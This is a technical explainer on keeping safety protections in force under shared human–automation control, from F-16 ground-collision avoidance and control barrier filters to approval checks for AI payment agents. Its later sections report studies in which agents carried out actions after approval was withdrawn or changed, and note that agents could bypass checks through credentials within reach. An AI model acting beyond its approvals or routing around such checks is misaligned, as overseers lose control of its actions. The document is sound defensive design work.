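A pilot or driver may not have time to select a protection from a menu or ask a colleague. For fast tasks, the override should therefore be a movement the person would make anyway, such as pushing harder on the wheel, and should take clearly more force than normal use. At Key Largo, the driver's ordinary pressure on the accelerator counted as a decision to override the automatic braking. If even a quick movement would come too late, the designer has to limit what the automation can do, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS.

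People also get used to overriding. Nurses dismissed most of the soft-limit warnings on their infusion pumps, and if each warning had required an extra confirmation, they would probably have clicked through that out of habit too. It would be better to remove false alarms. Suppose Mira's scan stops 100 messages a week and only 5 contain a real leak. She will soon expect every alarm to be false. If most of the false alarms come from price lists addressed to the customers they were written for, the company could change the scan to allow those. It might then stop 15 messages, 5 of them real leaks, so one alarm in three would be real instead of one in 20. A record of overrides would help find such patterns, but the company would also have to check that the new exception doesn't let real leaks through.

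Emergencies are the strongest argument against requiring a second person. A doctor who needs a paralysing drug at once can't wait for a colleague to approve it. One person should be able to act alone in such cases, with a review afterwards. Staff in a hurry will be tempted to call ordinary work an emergency, so the review should also check how often they use the exception. If they use it every day, they may be abusing it, or the normal procedure may be too slow for the work.

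Lauber's point about training also applies to emergency overrides. People who have never practised using an override may not be able to use it properly when they need it, so they should rehearse both using it and restoring the protection afterwards.

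## What engineering keeps a protection in force whoever is in command?

Engineers can put a protection where commands are carried out, so that it checks every command whoever gave it, or they can replace the protection with another when the mode changes. Boeing kept a protection in force by making the 777's low-speed function work in HOLD. Without a sensor signal, Tandem's insulin pump can't predict low glucose, so it caps the flow of insulin instead.

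If the protection stays the same in every mode, nobody has to know which mode is active, which people often get wrong. But some work can't be done with the usual protection on. A mechanic can't test the inside of a press if opening the guard always stops the press, so the mechanic needs a different protection while the guard is open.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a machine and its controller, which may be a person or a program. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

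To build a filter, an engineer first defines a safety margin, h(x). Here x is the state of the machine, meaning whatever the calculation needs to know about its situation, such as a car's speed and its distance from a wall. The margin is positive when the machine has room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then repeatedly solves this problem:

Choose u to minimise ‖u − u_req‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

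- u is the command that the machine will carry out.
- u_req is the command that the person or program requested.
- ‖u − u_req‖² is the squared size of the difference between the two. If a command has several parts, such as steering and braking, it adds up the squared differences.
- dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. It depends on u, because the command affects what the machine does next.
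- α is a positive number, chosen by the engineer, that sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The inequality limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit falls as the margin gets smaller. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres can shrink by up to 2 metres per second, and a margin of half a metre by only half a metre per second. At zero, it must not shrink at all. Even a driver who always reduced the margin as fast as allowed would only halve it about every 0.7 seconds, so it would never reach zero.

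Because computers act in steps, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) also gives a stepwise version, Δh ≥ −αh, where Δh is the change in the margin h over one step and α is a fraction. If α is 0.1, the margin may lose at most a tenth of its value per step.

The problem the filter solves does not depend on who requested the command, so the filter returns the same result for a pilot, an autopilot or a child in the captain's seat, as long as the machine is in the same state.

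The hard part is finding a suitable h. In every safe state, the machine must have at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Engineers call a function that meets this condition a control barrier function. A car's distance from a wall doesn't qualify by itself, because the distance is still positive when the car is one metre away at 30 mph and can't stop in time. h also has to account for the stopping distance.

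### A car at 8 mph

A remotely driven Tesla hit a fence at 8 mph, or 3.58 metres per second. At that speed, a car braking at 3 m/s² needs about 2.1 metres to stop (3.58² ÷ 6). If its sensors, computer and brakes take 0.25 seconds to respond, it covers another 0.9 metres before it starts braking. It therefore needs about 3 metres in total, whether a person or software is driving.

A human driver also needs time to notice the fence and start braking. If that takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.25, the car needs about 7.5 metres. A remote driver also has to wait for the video to arrive. A filter in the car avoids both delays if the sensors detect the fence.

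The safety margin is the distance to the fence minus the distance the car needs to stop:

h = d − v²/(2b) − vτ

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed, b is the braking of 3 m/s² and τ is the delay of 0.25 seconds. The command u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so:

dh/dt = −v − u(v/b + τ)

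Putting this into the filter's inequality and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter will allow:

u ≤ (αh − v) ÷ (v/b + τ)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the driver presses the accelerator hard enough to request 1 m/s². The table shows how the filter responds at four distances when the car is travelling at 8 mph.

| Distance to the fence | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
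|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7.0 m | 2.4 m/s² | Accelerates at 1 m/s², as requested |
| 7 m | 4.0 m | 0.3 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.3 m/s² |
| 5 m | 2.0 m | −1.1 m/s² | Brakes at 1.1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² |

At 10 metres the car does exactly what the driver requests, and at 5 it brakes against their command. With a higher α of 2 per second, the driver could still accelerate slightly at 5 metres, but the later braking would be sharper. The formula never requires more than 3 m/s² of braking while the margin is zero or more, so the car can always brake hard enough.

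In this arithmetic, the brakes respond at once and the 0.25 seconds is a reserve. Engineers designing a real system would calculate the margin at the point the car will have reached when the brakes take effect.

### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

A safety filter is one form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a controller that nobody can fully verify and intervenes when necessary. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers design the monitor separately from the main controller, so they can check the monitor thoroughly and optimize the main controller for performance. According to the tutorial, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have arrived years or decades after the controllers. A human operator is an extreme case of an unverifiable controller, because no method can verify a person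 in advance.

The classic design, Simplex, pairs a high-performance controller with a verified backup. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the backup as taking over when a safety condition is under threat. To decide when to switch, a monitor can continually simulate the backup and check whether it could still rescue the machine. If waiting any longer would make a rescue impossible, the backup takes over immediately.

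Simplex gives the operator complete freedom until it takes over, then none until the danger has passed. The filter in the car example intervenes earlier and more gently. Which is better depends on the task. A fighter pilot, for example, may need to dive close to the ground, and gentle resistance throughout the dive would interfere.

A person can also try again after the monitor blocks a command, and if the monitor makes occasional mistakes, one of many attempts might get through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that standard analyses of run-time assurance usually consider only one command at each decision. Repeated attempts don't defeat filters based on barrier functions, because these filters define a whole set of permitted commands, all of them safe. But this holds only if the filter has complete information about the machine's state and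 a correct model of the machine.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. According to US Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

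Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and some came too early and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched them off.

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off. It constantly calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. In tests, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the designers set the system to act later, when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. It gives visual and audible warnings, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

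The system acts so late that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions, the system's purpose, because the earlier warnings had shown that pilots switch off a protection that bothers them, and it can't prevent a collision when it is off.

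The system works the same way whether the pilot is distracted or unconscious. Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. Within seconds, the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet, while his instructor called repeatedly for him to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch said in December 2026 that it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). An older company page has the same figures, so the current number may be higher. Shapiro reports that the Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining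 service.

These are probably real rescues, because the system acts only when a pilot would have too little time to recover unaided. But a list of rescues doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. In development, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, which is good evidence that the manoeuvre works but weaker evidence about unusual emergencies.

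Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, but the F-16's designers also let them add to its pull-up without disconnecting it. The first pilot it saved also pulled back, reached 7 g and recovered at a higher altitude than the system would have managed alone. On Aeroflot Flight 593, by contrast, force on the controls disconnected part of the autopilot.

A second protection can conflict with the first. The Air Force laboratory also developed a system to stop fighters from hitting each other, but an automatic pull-up away from the ground could put an aircraft in another's path. Engineers therefore had to work on combining the two systems and deciding which command takes priority. The same problem can arise wherever several protections act on one control.

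Israel will also install Auto GCAS on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Do people mind a filter on their commands?

A fighter pilot may go a whole career without Auto GCAS intervening, but a filter that adjusts ordinary commands can intervene every few seconds. Oh and colleagues tested such a filter on 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator. Everyone drove for 5 minutes without help, then for 10 minutes in their assigned group, then for another 5 minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a gentle filter that stayed close to their own steering, accelerator and brake commands. Another 29 had a last-resort filter that took over completely at the limit, ignoring their commands. The other 25 had no filter, but they too had been told they might get help from AI.

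Drivers with the gentle filter almost never collided or left the track. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not train the filter against an opponent trying to cause a crash, because a filter trained that way would have made overtaking impossible.

The two filters felt different to drive with.

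| | Gentle filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| Sense of control | Not significantly different from no filter | Significantly lower than with the gentle filter |

The gentle filter intervened more often, but its average change was about 40% smaller. Drivers seem to have minded the size of the interventions more than their frequency. The unassisted group still reported the strongest sense of control, so the gentle filter may reduce that sense by an amount too small for this experiment to detect.

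Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their commands, so they could learn when it was acting, but not necessarily how to drive safely without it. The researchers warn that long use could make drivers over-reliant on the filter and slow the development of their own skills. These effects would matter most if another mode switched the filter off.

The filter learned its margin from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving, which took more than three weeks. Learning the margin avoids having to write down the physics of a racing car, but it loses the mathematical guarantee unless somebody separately verifies what the filter has learned. The low failure rate was measured on one track, with one car, in ideal weather.

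### Filtering after the commands have been combined

When a person and a machine both steer, two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose a robot arm is approaching a post, and the operator steers it left while the automation steers it right. Either command alone would miss the post, but their average would send the arm into it. A filter that checks each command separately would approve both, so the filter needs to check the combined command.

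Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, put a filter at that point. Ten people used a virtual-reality headset to move a robot arm among obstacles and put three cubes in a basket. They did the task with and without automatic assistance, and with either no obstacle handling, a penalty that discouraged the arm from going near obstacles, or the filter.

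Without the filter, people tended to have more collisions with assistance than when working alone. Adding the filter reduced collisions in the assisted versions, but people had the fewest collisions with the filter and no assistance. The experiment therefore supports checking the combined command, though it gives little reason to combine commands for this task.

On average, participants rated assistance with the filter highest, followed by unassisted control with no obstacle handling, though opinion was split between the two. With only ten participants, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant.

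The filter did not prevent every collision. In simulated runs past moving obstacles, with no person involved, the arm had about 2.1 collisions per run under the filter, 1.6 under the penalty and 13.4 under neither. Collisions under the filter were shorter and shallower than those under the penalty. The filter worked in steps, used an approximate solution at each one and didn't account for the obstacles' speed, while the mathematical guarantee assumes none of these shortcuts.

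### Replacing a guard when a worker opens a machine

Factory machines show how to replace a protection. A worker adjusting a machine may have to open its guard and watch the machine move. The European Union's machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, sets four conditions for a mode that lets a machine run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The mode selector must apply all four at once.

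| Condition | Example on a machine that seals boxes |
|---|---|
| It disables every other control or operating mode | A colleague can't start the automatic cycle |
| Dangerous functions work only while somebody keeps operating the control | The sealing head stops when the worker releases the button |
| Dangerous functions run only in reduced-risk conditions, with no hazards from linked sequences | The head moves slowly, and the conveyor doesn't start after it |
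| Acting on the machine's sensors can't set off a dangerous function | A hand in front of the box detector doesn't start the sealing head |

If a machine can't meet all four, selecting the mode must activate other protective measures that make it safe to work there. The same action that removes the guard's protection then also turns on its replacement. When Mira took over the mail window, no other protection replaced the scan.

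The regulation also makes mode errors less likely. The selector must be lockable in each position, and each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The emergency stop must work in every mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow somebody to restart it.

Another requirement is that protective devices either remain fully effective or stop the machine if the power or network connection fails. A status light that still shows a protection as active would not be enough.

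The European Union's regulation, as originally published in 2023, also ranks the remedies. Manufacturers must first eliminate or minimise hazards by design, then add protective measures against those that remain, and last tell users about the remaining risks. This order fits the Air Force's experience with warnings.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. A correction changed the date from 14 January, so older guides may give the earlier date.

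IBF Solutions' *Vertical recommendations for use* (2026) shows what reduced risk can mean on a press. A gap of more than 6 millimetres in the tool could crush a finger as it closes. One suitable safeguard is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the movement when something interrupts it. Another is a control the operator must hold down, combined with a maximum speed of 10 millimetres per second. At that speed, a 30-millimetre gap takes three seconds to close, which gives the operator time to let go.

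### Robots under manual control

Industrial robots usually work behind a fence, and opening the gate stops them. But a technician teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand inside the fence. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, therefore includes a reduced-speed manual mode, in which the tool on the end of the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, the tool travels about 6 centimetres in a quarter of a second, compared with half a metre at 2 metres per second.

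The technician also holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows the robot to move only while it is held in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. A frightened person may do either, and an ordinary button that allows movement while pressed would keep the robot going if the person clenched their hand. The technician has to give a separate command to start the robot moving.

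The middle position also makes the switch harder to defeat. A worker can tape down an ordinary button and walk away, but it is much harder to tape a three-position switch so that it stays halfway.

A replacement may protect against less than the original did. The fence keeps everybody away from the robot, while the enabling device mainly protects the person holding it. A second technician on the far side of the arm depends on the first one noticing them. Limiting speed also leaves some danger, both with the robot and with remotely driven Teslas, which are capped at 10 mph. Even a slow arm can trap a person against a wall.

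For this reason, engineers should normally keep the original protection if it can still get its data and doesn't prevent the work. Volvo's emergency braking met both conditions once Uber dealt with the interference between the radars. A guard that blocks access to the part needing adjustment prevents the work, so replacing it makes sense. The replacement should cover every danger the guard covered, or keep away the people it can't protect.

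### When a filter gets it wrong

A filter can calculate correctly and still fail if its model of the machine is wrong. If the car in the earlier example could brake at only 1.5 m/s² on a wet road, instead of 3 m/s², it would need about 5.2 metres to stop instead of 3. At 3 metres from the fence, the filter would calculate a margin of zero, but the car would need about 2 more metres to stop. Engineers can assume the weakest likely braking, but the filter will then intervene too early on a dry road and may annoy drivers.

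A filter also needs working sensors. It can't brake for a tree stump hidden in grass if no sensor detects the stump. A false reading can also make it brake for something that isn't there, just as one made the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS lower the nose. If a distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the designer can make the filter treat obstacles as half a metre closer than measured. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* cites research in which better estimates of the state allow a filter to be less cautious. Better sensors can therefore make a filter less intrusive as well as safer.

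Many sensors now rely on machine learning to recognise people and objects. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. They report that in May 2026 the EU removed AI safety components in machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the machinery regulation. That regulation already requires a special assessment of machine-learning safety components, so the gap in protection is only partial.

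Sometimes no safe command exists. If another car pulls out a metre ahead, the margin may be negative before the filter can act. The designer then has to choose a fallback, and giving the person full control is not always a good one. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) proposes a filter for cases where the automation's help destabilises the system it shares with the person. This filter always has a permitted option, because it can disengage the automation. Disengaging makes sense when the assistance is the source of the danger, but it would have been little use to the pilots of AirAsia Flight 8501, who had already lost their autopilot and needed help to keep the aircraft from stalling.

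Finally, a filter prevents only the harm that its designers defined. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that driving filters concentrate on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and checking that manoeuvres are possible. Its framework also checks whether a high-level command would take a vehicle into a restricted area or leave it without enough of its budget to finish the mission. Even these checks may not be enough. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus hit nobody, and a filter that measured only the car's distance from other objects could have approved the drive. To stop the car, the filter would have needed the rule about waiting for the bus and a reliable way to detect that the bus's stop arms were out.

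## How should an agent's guardrails work while a person shares control?

A guardrail should check the final version of an action just before it takes effect, whoever wrote it. The system also has to keep the action from changing after the check, limit each approval to what the person meant to approve, and tell the agent what happened while the person was in control.

### One payment, two designs

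Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $5,000. The agent drafts a payment of $4,800, which passes the limit check. A reviewer then changes the amount to $48,000 and presses Approve.

In the first design, the check runs only on the agent's draft. Nothing checks the new amount, so the company pays $48,000. The log shows that the payment passed the limit check and that a person approved it. Both entries are true, but the check applied to $4,800 and the approval to $48,000.

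In the second design, the check runs just before the payment is sent. It finds $48,000, stops the payment and requests an override. The reviewer may have typed an extra zero, or the agent may have dropped one, so the request should show the draft, the edit and the invoice together. If the invoice is for $48,000, someone authorized to exceed the limit can approve this one payment.

```
function pay(payment):
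    lock(invoice, limits, overrides)       # unlocks when the function ends
    to_use = []
    for check in [invoice_unpaid, supplier_approved, within_limit]:
        if check(payment, current_data):
            continue
        override = find_override(check, payment)
        if override is missing, expired or used:
            return blocked(check)
        add override to to_use
    mark_used(to_use)
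    record(payment, authors, to_use)
    send_to_bank(payment, unique_reference)
```

The function runs the same checks no matter who pressed the button, so an edit can't avoid them. An override must match both the failed check and the exact payment, so permission to pay $48,000 to one supplier doesn't cover $48,500 or a different bank account. The lock stops anyone from changing the invoice or the limit between the check and the payment.

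If the bank receives the payment but its reply gets lost, the program can retry with the same unique reference, and a bank that recognises the reference will not pay twice. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reference in its design for human approvals.

A limit on single payments doesn't stop ten payments of $4,800, which also add up to $48,000. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with a ledger that shows what the next action would complete, given everything before it. The ledger's monitor sharply reduced unsafe effects when it was used to block actions before they ran. In the payment system, the limit check could add up recent payments to the same supplier.

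### Checking what will actually run

Agent products have made the first design's mistake in several forms. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw in which an approval did not cover what the product then did. The vendors have fixed all 17. In 12, nothing changed after the approval; in one of these, the user approved a command without seeing its hidden arguments. In the other five, something did change, such as the contents of a script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows how such failures happen but not how common they are.

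Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action should require a complete, current approval for that exact action at the moment it takes effect. In a scripted test with LangChain's approval step, the unmodified framework made 14 changes to a ticket system, eight of them without valid approval. With the added check, every change with a current, exact approval went through, including one that a reviewer had edited, and all unauthorised changes were blocked. The test is close to the payment example, but its cases were artificial, and the same policy defined both the check and the right answers.

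The check must also confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves a payment against an invoice, and the supplier then sends a corrected invoice. A second manager approves the corrected version but then withdraws that approval. A program that looks separately for an active approval and for an approval of the current invoice will find both, even though no active approval covers the current invoice. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in cases constructed to show it, but it would be easy to introduce by accident.

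### Recording who wrote each part

After the reviewer's edit, the payment combines the reviewer's amount with the supplier and bank account the agent chose. A log entry with only "approved by reviewer" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the account number, a check that would be needed if an attacker had planted a false number in the invoice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record an edit as three linked items: the version before it, the change, and the version after it. Any later change makes the approval invalid. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) also records the reviewer, the reason, and whether the edit refined the agent's decision or replaced it. In one of its examples, an agent proposes a credit for a customer and a reviewer changes the amount. The new amount exceeds a second threshold, so the case goes to another reviewer. The $48,000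 payment could follow the same route.

The record can also determine which checks apply. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives each field of an action its own authority requirement, so permission to set one field doesn't authorise setting another. The payment system could accept the reviewer's amount but still require the account number entered by the agent to match the one on file for that supplier.

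A record of who wrote a payment doesn't prove that anyone read it. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

### Keeping the person's and the agent's permissions separate

An agent that works through an employee's login can usually do whatever the employee can. If the employee may pay up to $20,000 and the agent only $5,000, the bank can't enforce the lower limit unless it can tell which of them is making a payment. The agent therefore needs its own identity and permissions.

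If the agent and the reviewer have separate payment limits, it is unclear which one applies to a payment they both worked on. Suppose the agent drafts a payment of $4,800 and the reviewer changes it to $12,000. The agent's lower limit would block the payment, even though the reviewer could have made it alone. The reviewer's limit would allow it, but the money would go to a bank account the agent chose, in a larger amount than the agent could send itself. A reasonable compromise is to apply the reviewer's limit only after the reviewer has confirmed the supplier and the account.

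The agent must also have no other way to pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential for an irreversible action only to the component that checks the action. They note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the check. They assume that the agent can't reach the credential but don't explain how to ensure this in existing products.

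Permissions also need a clear scope. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes a classifier that approved deleting another user's files. When the request stated that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the classifier blocked the same deletion. "Pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 each" is therefore a safer instruction than "pay the invoices".

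### Letting approvals expire

Like overrides, approvals should end after use, after a set time, or when something they depended on changes. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) limits each confirmation to one execution of one unchanged action. Trusted software, rather than the agent, writes the confirmation message. Answering the agent's question doesn't count as consent. For example, a customer who explains why they might cancel an order has not yet authorised the cancellation.

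Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested what happens when circumstances change after a person approves an action. In one set of banking cases, a person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve, and another payment then reduced the balance. Agno, the framework running the agent, still made the transfer in all four cases with each of three models. In another set, the person withdrew an approved transfer and asked for a different one. The original transfer went ahead every time, because Agno carried out the pending action before processing the new message. A withdrawal therefore has to cancel the stored approval directly, because the agent may act before it processes a message.

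Agents can't reliably notice by themselves when their approval or its conditions change. Santos-Grueiro told five models to act only while both still held, then changed one or the other during the task.

| Model | Unauthorised completions without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
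| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Notices helped every model, but a change can come too late for the agent to read a notice about it. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent its own change before a notice could arrive. So the service still needs to check the approval when it acts. Claude Fable 5 has fewer cases because its provider's filters refused some requests.

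If one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, the first can issue a single-use permit that lasts a few seconds. If somebody withdraws the approval, the permit may remain valid until it expires, so a short lifetime limits the damage. But if the lifetime is too short, the permit will expire before it reaches the payment service. In one desktop test under overload, almost none of the permits lasting a tenth of a second arrived in time, compared with almost 99% of those lasting one second.

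### Making a pause hold

The agent may take other actions while the reviewer considers the payment. For example, it might ask for approval to pay a supplier and, in the same step, email the supplier that the money is on its way. If the reviewer then rejects the payment, the email will already have been sent.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks that ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused its own branch of the work, but a parallel action went ahead. Real models triggered the problem in 215 of 1,200 runs designed to make it possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem did not arise.

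While an agent waits for a person to approve one action, it should take another only if the second makes sense without the first. It can look up another invoice, but it should hold back an email announcing the payment that awaits approval. Developers could reply that the framework was right to send the email because the email never needed approval, and Khan accepts that the frameworks never formally promised to pause everything. A developer can group dependent actions under one approval, or hold every action with an outside effect until the person decides.

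### Handing control back

Suppose the agent gets stuck on a pop-up and the reviewer takes over, pays the invoice on the bank's website and hands control back. The agent's plan still includes paying the invoice. Before the agent continues, the system should do three things.

The agent should reread the invoice's status from the bank or the accounting system, because its own plan is out of date. Khan found that both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated actions after a pause because they restarted the interrupted step from the beginning. Three other frameworks kept the completed work. *Do Not Restart* (2026) studies handoffs between two models and uses much the same example, in which one model has paid an invoice, so its successor should only send the receipt.

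Approved actions can also be lost when an agent resumes paused work. Deng and colleagues found that the framework CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after restoring paused work. The approvals were still on record, but the actions were no longer in the queue. After the queue was repaired, CrewAI carried out all 672.

**Temporary permissions should end at the handback.** This includes any override or extra access that the person granted during the takeover. The agent should also reload the permanent rules from their source. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how such rules weaken when an agent works from a handoff note without seeing the full policy. In its baseline, an explicit block in the note stops the action but a caveat does not. A note saying that finance "usually approves" large payments might therefore not stop the agent from making one without approval.

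**Show what resuming will do.** Yan recommends showing what a resumed session will replay before offering a Continue button. The screen should also distinguish between restoring the conversation and restoring files or outside systems. For the payment, it might read:

- Done: you paid invoice 42, $4,800, at 10:14.
- Next: the agent will email the receipt to the supplier.
- Cancelled: your temporary permission to change bank details.

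This screen has to use current data too. In one of Yan's cases, Codex Desktop stored a usage figure as 82.0, which the program that reads saved sessions could not decode. The display stopped at an old point in the conversation even though the later work was saved on disk, so users risked repeating that work.

Resuming a paused agent can even reverse a person's decision. In LangChain, a developer can write a condition that determines which actions need review, and the framework checks it again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the action runs even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose payments to new suppliers require review, and a colleague adds the supplier to the approved list while the reviewer is deciding. A rejection would then have no effect. LangChain warns that the condition must give the same result both times, but saving the first result would be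 safer than relying on every developer to remember this.

### When a guardrail has to pause

Some guardrails can't run all the time. The action that pauses one should also start a replacement, as on a factory machine with its guard open.

| Guardrail that pauses | Reason | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen monitor | The user types a password | The browser accepts the password only on the company's registered sign-in page and blocks payments, messages and downloads |
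| Confidentiality scan run by an outside firm | A lawyer writes a privileged message | A simpler scan runs on the lawyer's computer, and the message can go only to named recipients |
| Network limits | The user installs a program | The computer can reach one download address for ten minutes |

While a person signs in, the monitor can usually keep watching everything except the password field. It should then check the new page before the agent continues. The log can record when the pause began and ended and which site was open, without recording any keystrokes.

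A registered sign-in page protects against a fake bank site but not against a malicious message inside the real one. Blocking payments and messages until the monitor is back on limits the harm such a message could do. The payment limit can stay on throughout, because checking an amount doesn't require access to anything private.

### Which published designs have researchers tested?

Several proposals cover parts of this design. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving human oversight from individual applications into a shared component. An agent sends the component a request, and the component decides whether to involve a person, which person, what they should do and how to reach them. A company could then change its approval rules once for all its agents. However, the component returns its decision to the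 agent, which then carries on, so the company would still need a check at execution to ensure that the agent does what the person approved.

Google puts protections in the browser, which both the employee and the agent use. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome's business version applies data-loss rules to agents just as it does to users' risky actions. An agent also can't reach data that its employee can't access, and the browser history labels pages that the agent opened in the background. If the rules work as described, they would stay on when a person takes over inside the browser. But the agent's access is limited only to the employee's level, and many tasks need much less.

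Yan sets out three requirements based on reported problems with coding agents. An interface should show where a permission applies, what result stopping had, and which state a recovery restores. The result of stopping includes which actions finished and which did not. In one case, one part of Codex reported an error although another part had already made the change, and the retry duplicated work.

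| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro: check at the moment of action | Tests with five models, LangChain and other agent software; computer-checked proofs of the central rules |
| Khan: outside gate that holds actions during a pause | Blocked the violations found in six frameworks; completed customer-service tasks without refusing a legitimate change |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: approval tied to an exact version | Replays of 271,035 past records and 999 artificial plans; no live use |
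| Shahid and colleagues: shared record of edits and handoffs | Two working implementations that pass conformance tests; no evidence yet on errors or harm |
| Cheng and Cheng: separate oversight component | Proposal only |
| Berschadski: browser rules for users and agents | Company description without test results |
| Yan: three interface requirements | Proposed as requirements to test |

The strongest evidence concerns software checks, which researchers can test thousands of times. Much less evidence supports the proposals about what people should see on the screen, although a person who misunderstands it can still approve the wrong payment.

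### Building a test matrix

A company can test its own system by listing every mode, intervention and guardrail. The payment system might have these:

| Modes | Interventions | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone | Approve | Payment limit |
| Agent asks before each payment | Edit | Approved-supplier list |
| Person and agent work on the same payment | Reject | Duplicate-payment check |
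| Person has full control | Take over | Confidentiality scan |
| | Hand back | Prompt-injection monitor |
| | Stop | |

Four modes, six interventions and five guardrails give 120 combinations. For each one, the tester should try one action that the guardrail should allow and one that it should block, which makes 240 runs. A few combinations make no sense, such as handing back control that the agent already has, but the tester should still try them because users will press those buttons by accident.

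The interventions tested have to match those the product allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, distinguishes systems where a person can only approve or reject from those where the person can also edit. A test that included only approval and rejection would never produce the $48,000 payment.

Transitions between modes need separate tests. Each of the four modes can change to three others, which makes 12 transitions, or 60 tests with five guardrails. The change can come before the check, between the check and the action, or after the action, so covering all three moments takes 180 tests. A change between the check and the action is the easiest to miss. In one experiment by Santos-Grueiro, approval disappeared just after a first check had passed. A second check shortly before the action missed all three such cases,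 while a check carried out together with the action caught them all.

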